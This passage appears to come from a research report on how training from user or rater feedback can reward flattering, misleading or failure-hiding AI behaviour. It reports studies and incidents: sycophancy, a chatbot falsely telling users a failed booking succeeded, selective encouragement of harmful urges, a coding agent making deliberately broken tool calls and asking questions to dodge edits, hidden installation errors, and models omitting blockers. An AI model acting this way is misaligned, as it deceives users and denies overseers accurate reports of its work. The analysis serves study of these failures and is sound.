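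The March version that OpenAI had just restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have played a part. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement issued just after the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams similarly concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts describes retraining the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which would settle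 the matter. Since the March version was already sycophantic, the signal added in April cannot be the whole cause.

### Why the A/B test favoured the worse model

An A/B test is a good way to find out which version users prefer. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so a difference in their ratings must come from the models or from chance. But both groups know equally little or much about which answers are wrong. If users like a wrong answer as much as a right one, their ratings won't reveal the error.

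Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid answers and to 70% of flattering, wrong ones. If flattering answers make up a share e of the total, the approval rate is 0.60 + 0.10e. A model that flatters 5% of the time scores 60.5%, and one that flatters 25% of the time scores 62.5%, so the worse model scores two points higher. That lead is about three standard errors with 10,000 ratings for each version and about 29 with a million, so a larger test would only increase confidence in the wrong choice.

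Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, effectively ran such a test and also measured how the answers affected people's judgment. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

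Nobody could check who had been at fault in those conflicts, so a second experiment, with 804 people, used written scenarios in which online readers had already judged one person to be wrong. Participants imagined themselves as that person and read either a sycophantic or a critical answer. Those who read the sycophantic answer rated the person's conduct as 62% more right, and again rated the answer's quality 9% higher. After either experiment, a company that looked only at ratings and return visits would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

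Waiting longer before measuring approval may not help much. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but HH had already done well on daily return, which is a step toward measuring that. A longer test would reveal the error only if users discovered it and changed their behaviour in response.

In the end, public complaints exposed the problem, because flattery is easy to recognise even from a screenshot of the conversation. False reassurance about a symptom is much harder to spot.

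### Training on users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced more extreme versions of this failure in simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round they treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, updated the model and repeated the process.

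One of their four settings directly involves false reassurance. A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and after training it told them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might give a thumbs-up and learn only much later, at the airport, that the booking had failed.

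In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users reward encouragement and the rest reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged the harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earns more approval than treating all users alike, because each group gets the answers it rewards.

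Such narrow harm is hard to find. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none from that 2% of users. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as before training.

They tried two remedies. The first was to mix in safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to use another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful. One variant used the removed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding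 them, and it was not clearly better than the others.

Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback is unrealistic. They mainly argue that the result requires only a small minority of real people to rate answers this way. The models were also small and are now old. Later work has partly addressed these limitations with data from real products.

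Meta trained a version of its chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can attach to a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts this reaction, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and compared three weights for the Love signal.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
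|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. This is why the chatbot trained with the highest weight on the Love reward sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. The Love reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, yet its scores predicted the live Love rate with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier models. The scores and the Love rate both measure whether users will react warmly, so their agreement is little evidence that the answers are true. Han and colleagues advise using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

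User ratings of Anthropic's Claude show more directly how much feedback depends on whether the user recognises the harm. *Who's in Charge?* found that the thumbs-up rate was above the baseline in conversations where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below it where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often expressing regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they can't show how the same person would have rated a more candid reply.

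This approval does not necessarily carry over in full to a company's models. The same study used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the rate of such replies by much. The reward model did not favor these replies the way users apparently did, but it did not penalize them either.

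*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on when sycophancy appears during training. It tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to continue text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes example conversations as well as preference data, so the finding does not show that user ratings are the cause.

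### How discarded failures taught Cursor's agent to fail

Cursor's agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. The 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trained it on live use. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases the result. A full cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current model. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

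To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call never led to a negative reward. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues do not publish their reward values, but simple ones illustrate the incentive. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then has an average reward of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. If the agent breaks the call instead, the attempt is discarded and the reward is 0, which is 0.6 higher. More generally, an honest attempt with a chance of success p has an average reward of 2p − 1, which is negative whenever the agent would fail more than half the time.

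Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a genuine attempt at −0.6 now scores 0.4 points higher. The penalty has to be more than 0.6 in this example, or the broken call would still score at least as well.

| Value of a broken call | The agent gains by breaking the call if its chance of success is |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | below 50% |
| −0.5 | below 25% |
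| −1 | never |

Training can make a behaviour more common even when the training data contains no example of it, because the probabilities of everything the agent might do next must add up to one. Each recorded failure makes the agent less likely to honestly attempt that kind of task, so the alternatives become more likely, including broken calls that at first occurred only by accident.

Discarding failures also makes the training results look better. For example, an agent might succeed on 90% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones. If it attempts them all, it completes 62 of the 100. If it makes broken calls on the hard tasks, the records contain only the easy ones and show a 90% success rate, but the agent completes only 54 tasks. A developer could notice this by tracking the number of examples the pipeline discards, which would rise from 0 to 40.

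*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same effect in a model trained on mathematics problems. At the start of one run, about 40% of the model's answers hit a length limit before reaching a conclusion. When the researchers left these answers out of training, accuracy among the finished answers rose, but cut-off answers became steadily more common and overall accuracy fell. They called this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing the task better. Counting cut-off answers as failures avoided the problem, even though some would have been correct with more room. Doing so did not reduce accuracy when the researchers later tested the model with a much higher limit.

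Discarding is not always a mistake. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), the share of attempts that were cut off fell from 28.9% to 2.3% in a training run that ignored them. In a run that counted them, it rose from 29% to 39% and the average reward collapsed. These were single runs with different starting rewards, so the comparison is rough. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* that ignoring more of the cut-off answers made a coding model's outputs grow faster towards the length limit. They got the best final results by ignoring only a random share of the cut-off answers that were neither repetitive nor already wrong.

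A sensible rule might depend on whether the developer or the model causes the gap in the data. The developer chooses the length limit, and an answer that exceeds it may have been on the right track, whereas a malformed tool call is the model's error. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains a research agent, makes roughly this distinction. It does not update the model directly on cut-off runs, but it stops a run at the first malformed call and treats it as a violation.

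Even a recorded error may have little influence on training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that in a long task with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore also inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond there without the hint as it would with it.

### Asking a question to avoid an edit

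Composer's other failure came from its reward function, not from missing data. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Jackson and colleagues write that this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, and that without a correction the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they don't say how.

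This is harder to fix than broken tool calls, because a clarifying question is often the right response. Suppose an edit with probability p of success is worth 2p − 1 and a question is worth 0. The agent should then ask whenever p is below 50%. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower that threshold to 40%, and a penalty of 1 would stop the agent from ever asking, even when the instructions make no sense. The right penalty depends on how much a question bothers the user and how much damage a wrong edit does, and programmers' reactions to edits alone don't provide that information.

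Cursor had earlier chosen to give inaction a reward of zero in its Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next change. Bad suggestions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a probability p of acceptance is then worth 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Showing nothing does a programmer little harm when the alternative is an unwanted suggestion, but an agent that keeps answering a request to change code with questions has not done its job.

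### Why only one of the repairs was a data fix

Cursor could fix the broken tool calls by changing how it handled data because it already had the evidence. Software can check a call's format with near certainty, without asking the user or waiting to see what happens. The company only had to stop deleting the broken calls and label them correctly.

OpenAI had no equivalent label to restore. Its records already contained the flattering answers, marked with a thumbs-up, and discarding all the ratings would have removed the useful complaints too. It needed a way to evaluate answers that was less easily swayed by flattery than its users were. After the rollback, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the A/B results look good.

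Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and are less forgiving. That is plausible for an agent that stops editing, although the company's monitoring caught that problem. It is less plausible for mistakes that programmers do not see. If Composer writes code with a security flaw and the programmer keeps it, Cursor gets feedback within about an hour that the edit stayed in the code, but the flaw may not be discovered for months. Keeping every record would not help, because the edit would be recorded as a success.

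## Raters who cannot see the failure they are judging

A programmer who keeps an edit with a hidden security flaw is judging work they can only partly see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF learns from such raters. It assumes that the raters are sincere and supply unlimited comparisons, so the failures come from what they cannot see. Under these conditions, an assistant can learn to hide its mistakes and to waste effort proving that it made none.

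### An error that never reaches the log

In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log file. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with error messages suppressed. If it suppresses them, a successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one leaves no trace, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.

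For each outcome, the table shows the *return*, which is its total reward under the rater's own values, and the return the rater believes it has. When a log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a probability h that it hides a failed installation. Hiding a failure carries an extra penalty r, which is 1 here, as in the paper's main experiments.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return the rater believes in |
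|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, with or without the addition | Success | 11 | 11 |
| The assistant stopped | Nothing | 1 | 1 − 6h |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | 1 − 6h |
| CUDA failed, error shown | An error | −4 | −4 |

The rater has to average over the explanations that fit the log. Let x be what happened, O(x) the log it produces, and B(y | O(x)) the probability that the rater gives to explanation y. If G is the true return, the return the rater believes in is

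G_obs(x) = Σ_y B(y | O(x)) × G(y)

A reward model trained on this rater's comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The gap between them is the *overestimation error* where G_obs is higher and the *underestimation error* where it is lower. When h is 0.5, the rater values the silent log at −2. A hidden failure has a true value of −5, so the overestimation error is 3.

An openly reported failure gets −4. Hiding it therefore wins when 1 − 6h is greater than −4, which means whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%. For any penalty r, the condition is

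h < 5 / (5 + r)

A rater who is 80% sure that the assistant hid a failure still prefers the silent log to the honest error message, because the assistant may instead have sensibly left CUDA alone. A rater who minds concealment more needs to be less sure of a hidden failure before preferring the error message. The threshold is 50% if r is 5, and 10% if r is 45.

Suppose the installation works half the time and h is 0.5. Installing CUDA openly has an average return of 3.5, and the rater judges it correctly. Hiding the errors has a true average return of 3, but it looks like 4.5 to the rater, so training selects it. Cursor's agent had a similar incentive when its broken tool calls were not counted but its honest failures were penalized.

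The condition treats h as fixed. A rater who learned that the assistant hides failures would presumably grow more suspicious, and hiding would no longer help the assistant once h passed 83%. But the log never contains a hidden failure, so the rater would have to learn this some other way. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly about it, a case they describe as unrealistic.

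### Effort spent on proving that nothing is wrong

Making raters more suspicious does not always help. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying to install CUDA returns −2.5 on average. But stopping leaves a silent log, which this rater values at −4.4. Training therefore favors trying to install CUDA with any errors visible, even though the installation will probably fail, because this shows the rater that the assistant isn't hiding a failure.

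In the paper's other example, the log leaves out successes by default instead of failures. The assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails. The assistant can ask for a detailed log that also records success, but the rater dislikes reading it. If the NumPy installation works half the time and the detailed log carries a penalty of 1, installing NumPy with the default log is worth 3 on average, installing it with the detailed log is worth 2.5, and stopping after Python is worth 1.

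If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, training selects the detailed log. If the rater puts that chance at 90%, a silent log appears to be worth 5.5, and the assistant does best by not attempting NumPy at all. An attempt could fail and produce a visible error, while doing nothing always produces a silent log, which the rater takes for success.

### What Theorem 4.5 proves

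Lang and colleagues generalise from these examples by comparing *policies*, which are rules for how the assistant acts. For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true return and J_obs(π) the average return that the rater believes in. Let E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) be the average overestimation and underestimation errors. Relative to a reference policy ρ, the two failures are:

- *Deceptive inflation*: E⁺(π) > E⁺(ρ) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(ρ). The rater overestimates the assistant's work by more, and the work looks better.
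- *Overjustification*: E⁻(π) < E⁻(ρ) and J(π) < J(ρ). The rater underestimates the work by less, but the work is worse.

If a policy π* is truly best but does not look best to the rater, and a policy π_obs looks best but is not truly best, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π* (Theorem 4.5).

The reason takes only a few lines. The rater's total error is overestimation minus underestimation, so for any policy

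J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, which requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall. If E⁺ rises, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since J_obs is also higher. If E⁻ falls, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, since J is also lower.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the training method treats the rater as having seen everything. Raters choose between two logs by a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the returns they believe each log earned, and these beliefs need not be accurate. Lang and colleagues expect real raters, who are less consistent than the formula assumes, to cause problems at least as bad. The conclusion also applies to direct preference optimisation,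 a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

A rater with a limited view does not always spoil the training. If CUDA installs half the time and the rater's suspicion is 90%, standard RLHF selects the open installation, which is also the best policy. Deceptive inflation also does not require an intention to deceive, because an assistant that merely repeats whatever earned high scores will meet the definition.

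### When a model of the rater's beliefs helps

A developer who knew what raters infer from each log could try to correct for those inferences, much as inverse probability weighting corrects for a known reporting rate. Lang and colleagues asked how much of the true return such a developer could recover from unlimited comparisons.

In the NumPy example, the developer can recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, and the comparisons imply that a silent log is worth 5.5. From logs with only one possible explanation, the developer can work out the rewards of the individual steps, and therefore that stopping after Python is worth 1. If v is the value of a quiet success, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v = 5.5, so v = 6.

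The CUDA example has no such solution, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant added the instruction that hides errors. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely, and the true reward for a successful installation is 10 in either case. A reward function that gives 20 for success with the instruction and 0 for success without it has the same average, so it predicts the same choices by the rater. An assistant trained on that function would always add the instruction. More comparisons of the same logs would give a more precise estimate of the average, but they could not determine the reward for each case.

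By Theorem 5.2, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant and any change that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation, and it must be achievable by changing the rewards of individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity* and write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. If this set contains only zero, the developer can recover the true return up to a constant.

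They tested the correction on a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Installs openly | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that it means success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (best) |
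| NumPy, 50% | 10% that it means success | Installs with a detailed log | Installs quietly (best) |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, since the ambiguity exists there too. They also construct a case in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would.

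When there is no ambiguity, the method tolerates small errors in the assumed beliefs. But even approximating those beliefs is hard, because they differ between people and nobody forms an opinion about every detail of a complicated system. As an alternative, the paper mentions combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. In the CUDA example, a rater who saw the command as well as the log could tell the two kinds of success apart. In other settings, raters might get a better view by waiting until the outcome is known.

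### What raters approved under a time limit

Those calculations use formulas as raters, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people who had the evidence but little time to check it. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. One answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for problems that came with an average of 34 automatic tests. The researchers therefore knew which outputs were right.

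Wen and colleagues used two reward models for question answering. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about passages of this kind. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

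After training, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the question-answering outputs. They had the passage and three minutes for each question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

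| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% reported in the paper's abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved wrong outputs at least 50% more often. The comparison covers only problems that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in the number of errors cannot explain the increases.

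Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, raters' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The raters' effort had not dropped, since they used their full three minutes on the questions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. One of its programs passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

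Before RLHF, people already approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs, which shows how hard the errors were to see. Training caused the increase from there. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the known answers. Accuracy then improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase.

### Whether this was ordinary RLHF

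Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that the set-up was too unrealistic to show what standard RLHF does. The raters could read the passage, but neither reward model saw it, so neither could check an answer against it. The model being trained saw only a short opening portion of it. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the originals, it judged that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model that cannot find the right answer, and would get no extra reward for it, can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. In their reproduction, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

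The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. They then cut the passage again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy but does not fully explain the original pattern.

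A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long text. The original paper did not mention this choice and presented the training as standard practice.

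The critique gives good reason not to use 24 points as an estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that raters approved more wrong outputs from these particular models still holds. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll helped train a simulated chatbot to lie about failed bookings. Their objections are weakest for programming, where they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

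Neither team tested the case closest to false reassurance, in which the model has the information it needs and the judge does not. The original experiment withheld most of the passage from the model and all of it from the reward model, and the repaired version gave both the full passage. Training a model that has the full passage against a reward model that doesn't would show whether the model still learns to answer correctly or learns to persuade. It might learn to answer correctly, because true answers may be easier to argue for.

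### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Careful reading alone may not help if right and wrong answers look the same. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) looked for visible differences between the right and wrong answers of a model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers build into apps. The model runs on the user's device, typically with no moderation by a server. The researchers collected 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong, and measured 15 features of each answer that a user could notice, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence.

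A classifier trained on these features scored 0.548 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The confidence interval, 0.525 to 0.571, is just above 0.5, but Pandey and colleagues treat the result as practically equivalent to guessing because they had set 0.60 as the lowest useful score. The model's own confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions whether the answers were right or wrong, so it didn't help identify errors either. Pandey and colleagues also state that these errors are harder to detect than those of any comparable model, but their score for Google's Gemma-3-4B is slightly lower, at 0.542.

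This audit shows that errors are hard to see. It does not show whether training made them harder to see, because Pandey and colleagues did not compare the finished model with an earlier version. They also tested classifiers instead of people. The classifiers' features leave out the meaning of the answer, so a user who knows the subject could still spot a mistake, though people tend to ask about things they don't know.

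Asking the same question several times worked better. When Pandey and colleagues drew five answers and measured how closely the answers agreed, the score rose to 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on mathematics. Withholding an answer when the samples disagreed reduced confident answers to questions with a false premise from 75% to 3%, and raised accuracy on the questions still answered from 43% to 83%. It also required more computation and left more questions unanswered. Because the method detects inconsistency, it would probably miss a false reassurance that training had rewarded often enough for the model to give it every time.

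### Whether a model reports its own failure

A rater who cannot see a failure could still learn of it if the model admitted it. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how reinforcement learning affects a model's tendency to admit failure. Their main task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report failed attempts. They then trained it with a reward that depended only on whether it solved the puzzle, so it received the same reward whether it admitted a failure or concealed it.

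Over 20 full training runs, the average disclosure rate changed little, from 0.677 before training to 0.628 after, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below. One might have expected admissions to disappear, because they occur only in failed answers, and the training method lowers the probability of everything in an answer that does worse than others to the same puzzle, including the admission. In a small pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised the disclosure rate by 0.19 on average.

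Final disclosure rates ranged from 0.257 to 0.903 across individual runs, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490. False claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of the failures in which the model finished its answer. Even with the random seed and the data fixed, six variations in how the computer rounded and grouped its calculations produced disclosure rates from 0.186 to 0.848.

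A control experiment explains part of this instability. Feng and colleagues taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" in some answers, with nothing in the prompt to determine which ones. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. So a habit that doesn't affect the reward can survive training if the earlier examples tie it firmly to a cue, but it drifts if they specify it loosely.

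Training affected the reliability of disclosure, not its average level. Software checked every answer instead of human raters, so this effect did not come from human feedback. The main experiments used small models. Disclosure also varied widely in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, though their success at the task also varied more.

Feng and colleagues reduced the differences between runs by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on answers that failed but were in the right format. The penalty lowered accuracy somewhat in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it slightly in the 7-billion-parameter model. Because the penalty preserves the starting model's behaviour, it helps only if that model already reports its failures.

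The results also weaken conclusions from a single training run. A developer who trained this model once could have found that reinforcement learning made it much more candid or much less candid. Wen and colleagues compared one trained model per reward with its starting point, so some of the differences they measured might not recur in another run, although all three were in the same direction.

The same caution applies to a recent finding about leading models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers the problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

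An unmentioned obstacle is like the silent CUDA log because the user receives work that looks finished and has no reason to suspect that part of it is missing. The comparison between finished products does not show that human ratings, or any other particular part of the training, caused the change, because the products may differ in many ways.

OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A developer can therefore get some of the missing information by asking for it. To measure how much is still missing, the developer needs tasks with known obstacles, such as a file the tester has deleted, so that it is clear what an honest answer should mention.

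## Bank loans: guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

A bank can't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, whereas a developer can ask a model which obstacles it met. The bank's accounts show the loss when a borrower defaults, but the bank sees no sign of its mistake when it refuses someone who would have repaid. The probability of observing the error is therefore close to 1 for a bad approval and 0 for a wrongful refusal. An approval resembles a chatbot's warning because it leads to evidence about whether it was right, while a refusal, like a reassurance, does not.

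*Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment data are missing for 86% of the applications. The default rate on the issued loans was 16%. Based on these records alone, the rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89% if LendingClub had approved everyone.

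Banks usually decide whom to lend to with the help of a scorecard, a model that estimates an applicant's chance of default. They train it on past borrowers and then apply it to all applicants. Reject inference methods estimate how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so that banks can train the scorecard on them too.

### How retraining preserves a mistake

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that regularly retraining a bad scorecard on new loans can make it worse. In the paper's simplest example, 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B.

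Everyone in groups A and B would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It adds θ to the score of anyone in B and subtracts θ from the score of anyone in A, and the lender approves applicants who score 0 or more. The predicted chance of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^−score).

If this model were trained on everyone, θ would be 0 and the lender would approve all applicants. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it rejects everyone in group A and sees repayments only from B. Since everyone in B repays, retraining raises θ to its upper limit. If that limit is 3, the model gives B a 95% chance of repaying and A a 5% chance, and more data from B won't correct this. The example is deliberately extreme because θ alone determines both groups' scores, so raising B's score lowers A's. A more flexible model could score the groups separately, but it would still have no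 data on A.

Predictions can also be "performative", meaning that they change the people they describe. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, studied borrowers whose scores fell by an average of five points because of one extra recorded credit inquiry. Defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier negative marks on their credit records, but did not change among people with clean records. A low score can therefore help cause a default that then seems to confirm the score.

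Valdrighi and colleagues address this by training against a near-worst case for each rejected applicant. They assume that the chance of repayment changes only gradually between similar people, so the nearest accepted applicants limit how high or low a rejected applicant's chance can be. In a simulated market with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants, this method stayed closer than its rivals to the model that a lender with complete data would have reached. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly improved on training with only the latest accepted applicants. However, a lender can't work out how gradual the change is using accepted applicants alone. In the main experiments, the researchers assume that the lender knows this, and in a further one they estimate it from a few applicants accepted at random.

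Retraining can also make a failing model look better. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) put several reject-inference methods through repeated retraining on three real data sets. Accuracy rose while recall, the share of defaulters that the model identifies, collapsed. Accuracy can rise without any improvement in the model if defaulters become a smaller share of the borrowers on record. A model that predicts everyone will repay is 80% accurate when 20% of those borrowers default and 95% accurate when 5% do, but it identifies no defaulters in either case.

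### What stands in for the missing outcomes

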